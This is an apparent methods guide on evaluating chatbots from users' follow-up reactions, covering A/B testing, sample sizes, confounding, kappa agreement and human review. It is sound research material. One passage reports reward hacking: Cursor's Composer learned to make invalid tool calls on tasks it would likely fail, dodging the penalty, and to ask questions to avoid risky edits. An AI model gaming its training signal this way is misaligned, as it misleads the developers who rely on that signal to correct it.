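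Randomising every turn means that one version may have to continue a conversation after the other's mistakes. This happens to both versions equally often, so it doesn't favour either in the immediate comparison. But the result describes conversations that mix two versions, which no user will have after the launch. Randomising whole conversations is a compromise. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this with software agents. Each conversation kept one variant throughout, even if the user came back to it later, and the same user could get different variants in different conversations.

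Earlier conversations can still influence later ones, especially if the chatbot remembers them. Airbnb looked for this kind of carry-over in its search engine, where a coin flip for each search decides which of two ranking systems picks the first result. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports no carry-over between back-to-back experiments. A chatbot's mistakes probably affect users for longer than a list of holiday homes does, so developers should test their own chatbots for carry-over.

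Randomisation also doesn't show which feature of a response made the difference if the better version is, say, both more accurate and more polite. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrate the problem in reward models, using simulated preferences that depended on a response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, reward-model accuracy was 67.8% on similar new examples but 59.7% on examples where the qualities conflicted. The correlation was 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on. A developer who wants to know whether politeness matters should randomise it separately, for example by serving the same answer with and without an apology.

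### How many reactions a test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reactions per version is roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the complaint rate. With the 17% that Peng and colleagues found among WildChat follow-ups, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 16 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.01², or about 22,600 reactions per version. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

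This assumes that every reaction is independent. If each user stays with one version and contributes $m$ reactions with correlation $\rho$ between them, the developer applies the earlier correction for repeated labels and multiplies $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten reactions per user and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which gives about 63,000 reactions per version.

If every user instead gets both versions equally often, their temperament affects both and cancels out. The factor is then $1-\rho$, or 0.8, as long as nothing carries over from one version to the other and the difference between them is about the same for every user.

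| Design | Reactions per version | Users in total |
|---|---|---|
| One reaction per user | 22,600 | 45,200 |
| Ten per user, one version each | 63,000 | 12,600 |
| Ten per user, five with each version | 18,000 | 3,600 |

Longer conversations may not make up for a lack of users. In a simplified model, Li finds that extra turns reduce the estimate's uncertainty only if the user and the chatbot respond weakly to each other. If they respond strongly, small early differences grow and each extra turn makes the estimate less certain.

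Real improvements can be smaller than one percentage point. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that an update to Composer, Cursor's coding model, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% in a live test. If that is a relative change from a rate of 17%, the difference is about half a point, and detecting it would take about 80,000 independent reactions per version. The updated model was also 10.3% faster, so users may have reacted partly to the speed.

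When users contribute several reactions each, resampling whole users is a simple way to get valid error margins. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) did this in a test of a customer-support agent, with 17,552 conversations for the old system and 17,745 for the new one. Each resample included all the conversations of every customer drawn. The new agent automated 80.8% of conversations, up from 63.3%, but average satisfaction was slightly lower.

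### A crisis-counselling study without randomisation

Sometimes a developer only has data from a system they can't experiment on. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) had this problem when they studied Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress, for *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. They wanted to know whether the service should give more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing long messages or using positive language.

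The study covered the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors and used two outcomes. The first was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Only 29% of conversations received a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did, or the texter stopped responding.

Suppose counsellor J is more upbeat than counsellor K and gets better ratings. Write $Y_J(C_J)$ for J's average outcome with J's own texters, and $Y_K(C_J)$ for the outcome K would have had with those same texters. The naive difference then splits into two parts:

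$$Y_J(C_J) - Y_K(C_K) = \underbrace{Y_J(C_J) - Y_K(C_J)}_{\text{effect of the counsellor}} + \underbrace{Y_K(C_J) - Y_K(C_K)}_{\text{bias from who was assigned to whom}}.$$

The assignment bias could be large, because texters differ by time of day. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. Suicidal thoughts were involved in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon.

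A second bias would remain even if J and K got similar texters, because counsellors' behaviour depends on what texters write. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, so the counsellors who say it most may just have had more grateful texters, and telling every counsellor to say it more often would achieve nothing.

Zhang and colleagues addressed each bias. They compared only counsellors who worked in the same three-month period, on the same day of the week and in the same six-hour block, because the service assigns texters to counsellors more or less at random within a shift. They also measured each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones, so that an unusually grateful texter could affect only one of the two measurements.

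These corrections removed much of what the simple comparisons had found. At first, every habit compared differed significantly between good and bad conversations. For example, properly closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0, but abandoned conversations are short because the texter left. Counsellors with longer conversations also had a much higher share that closed properly. This link shrank drastically when habits and outcomes were measured in separate conversations, and it was no longer significant within shifts. The apparent benefit of positive language also came largely from the circumstances. But counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose words were closer to the texter's own, still tended to get better ratings.

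The effects that remained were small. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would get better outcomes, based on their past habits. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for proper closure, compared with 50% for guessing. The within-shift comparison is also imperfect, because the service prioritises clear cases of suicidal thoughts and experienced counsellors may handle several conversations at once.

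The within-shift comparison also works well for chatbots if the developer knows how the product assigns versions. If the product assigns them at random within each region and subscription plan, the developer can compare reactions within the same region, plan and week. But if a router sends hard prompts to a stronger model, the comparison also has to match on whatever the router used to judge difficulty.

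Measuring behaviour and outcomes on separate conversations is less useful for chatbots, because the method needs many counsellors with different habits and a developer may have only ten versions of a chatbot. Chatbot users also come back, so the developer should put all of a user's conversations in the same half. Even then, the method can only suggest which versions have habits that please users, and it can't label an individual response.

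### FACA and repeated attempts at one task

A simulated user, unlike a real one, can go through the same task several times and react to a different response each time. Zhao, Wen and colleagues use this in Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), their method for training customer-service agents.

In the standard method they compare it with, the agent makes several attempts at each task, and a program checks the final state of a database to see whether each attempt succeeded. Every step in an attempt then gets the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later repaired. FACA adds separate credit for each step:

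1. A language model plays the user and privately labels each of its messages with a strategy, such as confirming, asking for clarification or challenging a solution.
2. FACA converts the strategy into a score. Confirming, finishing or supplying requested information counts as +1, and asking for clarification, challenging or changing one's mind as −1. Vague replies count as 0.
3. It compares the score with those at the same turn in the other attempts at the same task, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
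4. It adds half of the result to the credit for the final outcome. This credit applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message.

Suppose the user confirms in six of eight attempts at a given turn and objects in the other two. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a confirmation becomes about +0.6 and an objection about −1.7. If the user objects in all eight, every score becomes 0 because every attempt got the same reaction. A task that draws complaints whatever the agent does therefore adds nothing to this part of the credit.

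The team trained two sizes of Qwen3 model both with FACA and without the reactions, keeping everything else the same. On nine sets of customer-service tasks, the average success rate with FACA was 5.91 points higher for the smaller model (40.57% versus 34.66%) and 10.22 points higher for the larger one (52.73% versus 42.51%). These are averages over three training runs, and FACA did better in every run.

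The two sets of telecom-support tasks accounted for about 64% of the total gain for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one. The larger model's success rate on one of those sets rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. FACA did worse on some retail tasks.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues suggest that telecom reactions are especially informative. Users have to change settings on their own phones, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked, while an airline customer may not see whether the agent changed the right booking. This makes sense, but it can't fully explain the gains, because this stage of training used only airline and retail tasks and the agent never received credit for a telecom reaction. It must have learned something elsewhere that was especially useful in telecom.

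The FACA agent may have learned to let the user act. For the larger model, the team examined 73 tasks from one telecom set that only the FACA agent solved in one of the runs. In 68 of them, the other agent reached the error limit. In one example, that agent tried five times to use phone controls that only the user could operate, while the FACA agent tried twice and then asked the user to do it.

FACA's simulated user is much easier to learn from than a real one. It always replies until the task ends, and it states its strategy, so nobody has to detect sarcasm or politeness. Its replies also aren't affected by bad moods or trolling. The tests used simulated users too, so the gains don't show that real customers would be better served.

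Even a randomised experiment on simulated users may not isolate the response. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such experiments, including tests that compare two versions of an agent, are really observational studies. A simulated user has no fixed identity, so a change in the agent's wording may also change the sort of person the model simulates. In one of the paper's tests, simulated users discussed a book or film with agents that had different instructions. The researchers also asked the simulated users about traits such as politics, religion and income, so that the analysis could adjust for those traits.

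*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) starts its simulations from the beginnings of real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. This makes the simulations somewhat more realistic, but a model still has to generate the user's reaction, as with the replayed conversations discussed earlier.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test reruns an analysis with reactions that can't carry information about the response. If the effect remains, something else produced it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues ran two such tests on the smaller model. One moved each reaction to a different turn, and the other gave reactions a random sign. They also reversed the signs, which isn't a placebo because reversed reactions still carry information. Each row shows the success rate from one training run.

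| Reactions used in training | All nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Correct | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Moved by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random sign | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed sign | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Both placebos removed the gain, even though they also gave different steps different amounts of credit. The gain therefore depended on the reactions having the right sign and being attached to the right turn. With only one run per row, the small differences between the placebos and training without reactions could be chance.

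Developers can run similar tests on real logs by shuffling reactions within groups that share a topic and turn number, and within users who have enough reactions. Shuffling all the reactions at random is too easy a test because it breaks their links with users, topics and turns as well as with responses, so a badly confounded analysis would pass. Suppose a reward model trained on the real labels ranks 75% of test pairs correctly, and one trained on labels shuffled within topics ranks 71% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the topic alone can account for 21 of the 25 points above chance.

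Another test uses an outcome that the response can't have affected, such as the user's reaction to the *previous* response. If users who received version B had complained more at the turn before, the two groups already differed before the response. A developer can also randomly split users between two copies of the same version. Over many such trials, about 5% should show a significant difference at the 5% level. If far more do, the error margins are too narrow, often because the analysis treats reactions from the same user as independent.

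### Adjustments that add bias

Adjusting for an additional variable can move an estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure, as Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) explain with causal diagrams in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. With next-turn reactions, the variable that causes this problem is usually one that the response itself influenced.

Comparing only the users who replied can bias a randomized experiment, because the response affects who replies. Suppose two versions of an assistant each serve 1,000 randomly assigned users, and 100 users of each version reply with a complaint. Another 300 users of version A reply without complaining. Version B ends every response with a question, so 600 of its users reply without complaining. Among users who replied, the complaint rate is 100/400 = 25% for A and 100/700 ≈ 14% for B, although the same number complained. Random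 assignment made the two full groups comparable, but not the subgroups who replied, because B's question drew replies from contented users who would otherwise have left.

Developers should therefore divide complaints by all assigned responses, which removes the false difference in the example. In WildChat, about 61% of responses get a follow-up, so a complaint rate of 17% per follow-up is about 10% per response.

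Adjusting for response length can hide a real difference, just as adjusting for distance from the end of the conversation did in an earlier example. Suppose users complain about 20% of long answers and 10% of short ones, and version A gives long answers 80% of the time while version B does so 20% of the time. Users then complain about 18% of A's answers and 12% of B's. If the developer adjusts for length, the difference disappears, even though users prefer B because its answers are shorter. Adjusting for the topic of later turns can also hide a difference when a version has changed what users ask for, as in Li's example. That adjustment measures something different, how the versions compare on the same requests, and it may also make the users less comparable.

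Discarding examples can do as much harm as adjusting for a variable. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions while the model is in use, and originally dropped examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because dropping those examples removed the penalty for failing. They fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

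A sensible default is to adjust only for variables fixed before the response, but adjusting for some of these can also add bias. Suppose a busy server sometimes switches users to a smaller model, and the load has no other effect on their reactions. This switching is close to random, so it provides some of the fairest comparisons in the logs. Adjusting for server load removes those comparisons and leaves the ones where users or prompts determined the model, which makes any remaining confounding worse.

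After each filtering step, the developer can check what share of the assigned responses remains for each version. If 95% of one version's responses remain but only 80% of the other's, the filter is probably removing responses because of something the versions did.

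## Checking the labels against human judgments

A randomised test can show that one version of a chatbot draws fewer complaints than another, but not that the labeller recognised the complaints correctly or that the responses deserved them. A developer has to check these separately, by comparing the labels with how a person would read the users' replies and by comparing the users' reactions with independent judgments of the responses.

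A label can correctly describe a user's reaction without matching the quality of the response. When a user swears at a chatbot for refusing to explain how to build a weapon, "complaint" is the right label for the message, but a competent reader would still call the refusal good. A label can also match independent judges' view of the response but misdescribe the user's reaction. This may happen if a labeller marks a good response as praised when the user expressed no opinion and only made an unrelated request.

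### What kappa measures

Most studies report agreement as kappa, because raw agreement looks good whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters read the same 100 conversations and each calls 6 of them bad, but only 2 of those are the same. Each rater has called 4 conversations bad that the other accepted, so they disagree on 8 and their raw agreement is 92%.

Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance if they kept the same overall rates:

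$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Expected chance agreement here is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 88.7\%$, so the observed 92% agreement gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If each rater had called half the conversations bad, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the model's labels for satisfied users matched human labels 91.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.685. The raw agreement is almost the same as in the invented example, but the kappa is much higher. Their other scores imply that about 16% of the cases counted as satisfied, so chance agreement was lower than in the example. The kappa between two people was 0.70, so the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. But people had not labeled more than a quarter of the model's satisfied cases as satisfied.

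Kappa and raw agreement also depend on how the researchers chose the sample. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two authors judged whether the chatbot had completed the task in 300 WildChat conversations, without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. They drew the sample equally from conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. The two authors agreed with each other on 62% of labels (kappa 0.25). The first agreed with the model on 52% and the second on 39%. After reweighting to the real mix of labels, in which failures are rare, the first author's estimated agreement rose to 72% and the second's to 81%, reversing their order. A developer should publish both the balanced and the reweighted figures, because the balanced sample shows how well the model recognises failures, while the reweighted figure mostly reflects the common cases.

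Some of the disagreement came from the question itself. The model's answers mostly reflected whether the conversation contained a task concrete enough to complete, and a conversation consisting of "Hi" contains no such task.

### How well a labeller reads replies

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, with two of the researchers independently labelling about 54 of them. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 for the six detailed labels (praise, the four negative categories, and none). That is good agreement, though outside raters with the same guidelines might agree less than the people running the study.

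They then tested GPT-4o-mini on two datasets. The preselected set came from the 2024 study that introduced the categories, and every reply in it contained feedback. The other set consisted of full conversations, in which the model had to label every user message after the first.

| | Preselected replies | Full conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, feedback or none | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy, positive, negative or none | 60.2% | 55.4% |
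| Accuracy, six labels | 47.4% | 49.0% |
| Share of marked replies that contained feedback | 100% | 61.1% |
| Share of feedback that the model marked | 69.2% | 35.9% |

The 100% is guaranteed because every reply contains feedback, so a labeller can't raise a false alarm. Preselection also removes the hardest part of the job, deciding whether an ordinary message is a reaction. By Liu and colleagues' counts, 83% of the messages in the full conversations contained feedback, so a labeller that marked every message as feedback would have been twice as accurate as GPT-4o-mini.

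The exact scores are doubtful because the two-way score on full conversations is lower than the three-way one. Merging the positive and negative labels cannot lower accuracy, so the two scores can't come from the same set of predictions. Even so, a labeller that misses nearly two-thirds of the feedback is poor. Newer models would probably do better. The instructions also matter, and with the prompt from the 2024 study, accuracy on the six labels was only 22.3%. A test of any labeller should use whole conversations with ordinary replies in their natural proportions.

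The raters should also write down their own label before they see the model's, because people may accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have produced themselves. For *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators checked problems that GPT-4 had flagged in chatbot dialogues. On average they accepted 86% of its detections, but their agreement with one another was low, with a kappa of 0.359.

### Why one study finds feedback in 18% of replies and another in 92%

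The labeller that Peng and colleagues used found feedback in 18% of WildChat follow-ups. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%).

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of feedback. In their first count, Peng and colleagues treated a message as neutral unless it explicitly expressed feedback. Liu and colleagues used the broader categories of the 2024 study, which include rephrased questions and requests for something missing from the response. An early version of that study, *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), states that it uses only "unambiguous and explicit cues", but it counts rephrasing as one of them.

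Peng and colleagues' manual check suggests how much this could explain. About 14% of the neutral messages they inspected were follow-up questions related to the previous response. Counting all of these as feedback would add about 11 percentage points (0.14 × 82) and bring the total to roughly 29%. To get near 92%, Liu and colleagues must have either counted many messages that Peng and colleagues would call unrelated new requests, or used unusual conversations. Their conversations were long, with more than five follow-ups each, compared with about one and a half in WildChat as a whole. People who stay that long are often revising the same piece of work. Labelling the same few hundred replies under both sets of instructions would show how much each explanation contributes.

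The definitions also differ on whether a follow-up question counts as positive or negative feedback. When Peng and colleagues built their training data, they added a level called positive engagement because they thought a relevant follow-up question shows that the user is involved. Liu and colleagues would label some of the same questions as requests for clarification, which they count as negative. They also mention a scheme by Shaikh and colleagues in which "follow-ups" fall outside the feedback categories. Suppose a user gets an explanation of compound interest and asks, "What if it's paid monthly?" Depending on the scheme, that message could be labeled positive, negative or not at all. A developer should settle such cases in writing before measuring agreement, since raters who share an arbitrary rule can still reach a high kappa.

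### OpenAI's interaction-quality label

David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, explains on the blog forklightning that GPT-5 classified single messages and could use the ten previous messages as context. The kappa of 0.13 that Thoughtful Technologist reports for interaction quality measures agreement among the human raters, not their agreement with GPT-5.

Two raters can agree about most conversations and still have a kappa of 0.13. If each rater had called 10% of the conversations bad and the rest not bad, that kappa would correspond to 84% raw agreement. But of every ten conversations that one rater called bad, the other would have called only about two bad, when chance alone would give one. When people agree this little, we can't learn much about whether the model is right by comparing it with any one of them.

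Shi and colleagues' kappa of 0.70 shows that people can agree about satisfaction under some conditions. The two studies used different samples and questions, so the gap in agreement doesn't show that one team had better raters. Labeling would be easier with a sample that had more open praise and anger, or with a question that had more concrete criteria.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with direct feedback from users. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes a passage stating that messages asking for information or advice scored higher on both measures. This agreement is reassuring about the average for a large group, but much less so about individual labels. Two measures can also agree on a ranking because both are biased towards the same kind of request.

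Averages can still be useful when individual judgments are poor. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) reports kappas between 0.1 and 0.5 among people comparing chatbot responses, but still ranks the chatbots with statistical significance. It also reports that seven annotators accounted for all 54 cases found in which someone chose a clearly worse response. Collecting enough comparisons averages out random disagreement but not mistakes that favour one chatbot, so a low kappa is a reason to look at what the raters disagree about before collecting more data.

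### Correcting a rate for known errors

If a developer knows how often the labeller makes mistakes, they can correct a complaint rate with the formula used earlier for blunt and polite users. The labeller's sensitivity is the share of real complaints it catches, and its specificity is the share of other replies it correctly leaves unmarked. The false alarm rate in the formula is 1 minus the specificity.

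Peng and colleagues' labeller marked 17% of follow-ups as negative. If its sensitivity were 60% and its specificity 95%, the corrected rate would be (0.17 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 22%. In 1,000 follow-ups, the labeller would correctly mark 131 of the 218 real complaints and wrongly mark 39 of the other 782 follow-ups, for a total of 170 marked as negative.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 14% at a specificity of 90%, and zero at 83%, because false alarms alone would produce all the recorded complaints. If the developer estimated the two error rates from 100 real complaints and 300 other replies, the 22% estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, even with millions of labelled messages, and only more human labels would narrow it.

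The correction can also fail when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot. If 22% of follow-ups to both versions are complaints, but the labeller catches 60% of them for one version and 70% for the other, it will record about 17% and 19%. This might happen just because one version asks "Did that work?", which invites plainer answers. The developer should therefore measure the error rates for each version, or at least check that they are similar.

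These checks correct for errors in labeling the follow-ups. The 22% is the share of follow-ups that a person would read as complaints, and some of those complaints will be about good responses.

### Liu and colleagues: regenerating responses after complaints

The second check is whether responses that drew complaints were worse than others. For explicit ratings, they broadly were. Crowdworkers were far less likely to judge a BlenderBot 3 message good if the user had disliked it than if the user had liked it. For written replies, the main dispute has been about an indirect test. If complaints point to real faults, seeing the user's complaint should help a model write a better response, so a researcher gives the model the complaint, has it write a new response, and checks whether the complaint helped.

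Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new responses to each prompt whose original response had drawn a complaint, one from the prompt alone and one from the prompt, the original response and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, it preferred the response written with the complaint 48% of the time when its own input included the complaint, and 19% when the original prompt was the only context it was given.

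They then trained two small models on each kind of response, using 20,000 conversations per training set, and had GPT-4 score the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, each with one follow-up. WildBench's requests are longer and more complex. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Model and source of prompts | MT-Bench, prompt only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, prompt only | WildBench, with complaint |
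|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and made no real difference in the fourth, but it hurt in all four cases on the complex questions. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training.

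It is hard to conclude from this that complaints are uninformative, because GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint together with a weaker chatbot's response and may have copied that response's faults. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the complaint with the effect of seeing the weaker response.

The training is a bigger problem, because the small models learned to give the revised response to the *original* prompt, which didn't contain the complaint. If a user wanted a vegan pasta recipe but hadn't said so, the model learned to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan dish. A complaint that is accurate about one user's needs can therefore produce a bad training example for that prompt. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear, detailed requests, like those in WildBench, less closely.

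### Don-Yehiya and colleagues: do the judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that complaints are useful and that the model judges fail to detect this. Their comparison is cleaner in one respect, because the model revising a response was given that response in both conditions and only the complaint differed.

The first test used deliberately planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash introduced one of four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, into strong responses to 500 difficult prompts. It made 2,000 faulty responses and wrote a simulated complaint for each. A human check of 64 of these responses found that 92% were invalid. Two models then tried to repair the responses with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether they had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% without the complaint and 95.6%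 with it. The complaint raised the much smaller Qwen3-8B's repair rate by over 30 percentage points.

Those complaints told the model how to fix the error. On a subset of the data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried complaints that only named the problem, and others that only said the response was wrong.

| Information given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
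| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Implicit labels keep only the verdict and throw away the rest of the message. For both models, the verdict alone gave only about a third of the benefit of the full complaint, so developers should store the text of the complaint along with the label.

The team then used 1,000 real complaints, after filtering out those that seemed to concern only one user.

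| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision made with the complaint resolved it | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that revision in those cases | 34% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the comparisons in the last row without seeing the complaint. It could choose a response or declare a tie. When only one revision had resolved the issue, it often failed to prefer that revision.

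The experiments with planted errors help explain why. When the judge compared an original response with its corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time for every kind of error. When it compared two of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the fixed one only 54.6% of the time. So the judge could spot an error when nothing else differed, but often couldn't when both responses had been rewritten. Revisions made without the complaint contained more stylistic changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these swayed the judge.

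Judges also seem more likely to miss faults they couldn't have repaired themselves. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Qwen's revisions, was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only after seeing the complaint. This makes a model a poor independent judge in the cases where a user's complaint adds most.

### How much the dispute settles

The results with planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong and people agreed well with the judge about whether a revision had fixed it (kappa 0.81, 94 usable cases). Agreement was much lower for the real complaints (kappa 0.24, 63 cases).

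The test on real data is also somewhat circular. The judge saw the complaint and decided whether a revision addressed it. A revision written with access to that complaint will address it more often, whether or not the complaint was justified. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that models act on complaints, but it is weaker evidence that the responses got better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves describe the measure as an approximation on real data.

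The low kappa makes even that rise hard to interpret. If the judge's errors were unrelated to whether a revision had used the complaint, and the judge and a person marked about the same share of issues as resolved, a kappa of 0.24 would make the measured gain about 0.24 times the true one. Qwen's gain of 27 points would then imply a true gain of 112 points, which is impossible. Either the kappa underestimates the real agreement, which is quite possible with 63 cases, or the judge tended to favour revisions that had used the complaint.

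The figures of 34% and 54% depend on the same measure, because the judge's own verdicts determined which revisions were expected to win. If many of those verdicts were wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes in the direct comparison weren't mistakes. A revision can also fix what the user complained about and damage something else. The human annotators couldn't rule this out, and the team found it too difficult to have people compare the responses directly, because the responses were long and the topics varied.

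The evidence supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' warning about model judges more strongly than it supports their claim about real complaints. It doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results, which came from using complaints differently. Neither study measured how often independent experts who hadn't seen a user's complaint would also call the response bad, so developers have to measure this for their own products.

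### Drawing a sample for human review

The sample should come from the developer's own traffic. OpenAI used tests based on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, to predict how often three GPT-5 models misbehaved in production, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Error rates for reaction labels may not carry over from public data to production any better.

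The human review should also include responses that drew no reply. In an observational study, *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that unhelpful responses led users to delay or reduce their later use of an assistant. A review limited to responses with follow-ups would miss some of those failures.

A simple random sample would contain few complaints and hardly any praise. The developer can instead draw a random sample from each kind of reaction and reweight the results. In this invented example, the kinds of reaction are about as common as in WildChat.

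| Reaction as labelled | Share of all responses | Responses reviewed | Judged bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 10% | 300 | 50% |
| Neutral follow-up | 50% | 300 | 20% |
| Praise | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| No reply | 39% | 300 | 25% |

Of the 1,000 reviewed responses, 29.5% are bad. Weighting each row by its share of traffic gives 0.10 × 50 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.39 × 25, or about 25%. Complaints contain some information, since half of the responses that drew one are bad, compared with 22% of the rest. But only a fifth of the bad responses drew a complaint, so a developer who treated every response without one as good would mislabel the other four-fifths.

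The developer should review harmful requests separately, along with any other topic where a few wrong labels could do serious damage, because a random sample can easily miss those labels. Peng and colleagues checked 100 random labels from their finished data and found little noise. Before correction, about 0.3% of the labels had been wrong because users complained about justified refusals. A random sample of 100 would have had a 74% chance of containing none of these, yet they had ruined the reward model's scoring of refusals.

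### Judging the response, then the reply

At least two raters should judge each response from the conversation up to that point, without seeing what the user wrote next. They need enough expertise in the topic and a way to check the response, such as running the code or looking up the tax rule. They should also have the option to say they can't judge, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators did for 16 of their 110 cases with planted errors.

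The annotators for *Soda-Eval* struggled to judge a response when earlier ones had problems, so the researchers limited the faulty responses in the sample to the first one flagged in each dialogue. That simplifies the task, but it leaves out long conversations with repeated mistakes, where complaints are common. A developer could instead have raters note the earlier mistakes, then judge whether the latest response made things better or worse.

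After the raters record their verdicts, they can read the user's reply and label the reaction. They should then say whether the reply reveals a fault they missed. This second verdict addresses a weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in model judges and that human raters may share. A user who has run the formula on the real spreadsheet may know something that no outsider could see. Keeping the two verdicts separate prevents an angry message from changing the first one. It also lets the developer count how many complaints pointed to a fault the raters had already found, revealed one they had missed, added a new requirement, or were wrong.

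Where possible, the developer should also ask the original user about the response. The user knows best what their reply meant, and even a dissatisfied user can write "5 more". But users are less reliable judges of whether, say, legal advice was correct, so their answers should supplement the raters' verdicts, not replace them. The developer should wait to ask until the user has reacted, because a user who has just reported a wrong answer in a survey may not bother to tell the chatbot. Users who never reply can get the question later, through a notification or on their next visit.

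### Error rates by group, topic and turn

An overall error rate can hide groups for which the labels fail. The developer should report sensitivity and specificity for each user group, topic and range of turns, as well as how often raters judged the response bad after each kind of reaction. Language and dialect are especially important because labellers may misread politeness and bluntness.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares its classifier's labels with human judgments separately for each task, although the labels were "collaborative" and "directive" rather than "praise" and "complaint". Three annotators labelled 100 messages, with a kappa of 0.506 among them. The classifier's kappa against their majority label was 0.395 for messages about outreach writing, 0.217 for inventing acronyms and 0.199 for image generation. With only about 33 messages per task, each of these three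 kappas has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 points, a developer needs about 90 real complaints in each group. Crossing three user groups with five topics and three ranges of turns makes 45 combinations, which would require over 4,000 complaints. Reporting each breakdown separately would require about 450 if complaints were spread evenly over the five topics, because each complaint counts towards its user group, its topic and its range of turns. The developer can then collect more data for any combination that looks suspicious.

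### When not to use the labels

Before seeing the results, the developer should set the conditions for rejecting the labels. If careful raters can't agree on what the replies mean, the labels aren't ready for use. The raters should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and label a fresh sample. If agreement stays near the 0.13 found in the ChatGPT study, the developer should drop the question or ask users directly.

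The labels must also distinguish worse responses from better ones within each topic. A developer could reasonably exclude a topic from training unless raters judge responses with complaints bad more often than other responses, by a margin that chance can't explain. With about 80 responses of each kind, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if raters judge 42% of the responses with complaints and 22% of the others bad. A topic with too few reviewed responses to pass should be excluded until raters have reviewed more. Reactions to how the model handles harmful requests should be excluded in any case, because users making those requests often praise bad responses and complain about good ones.

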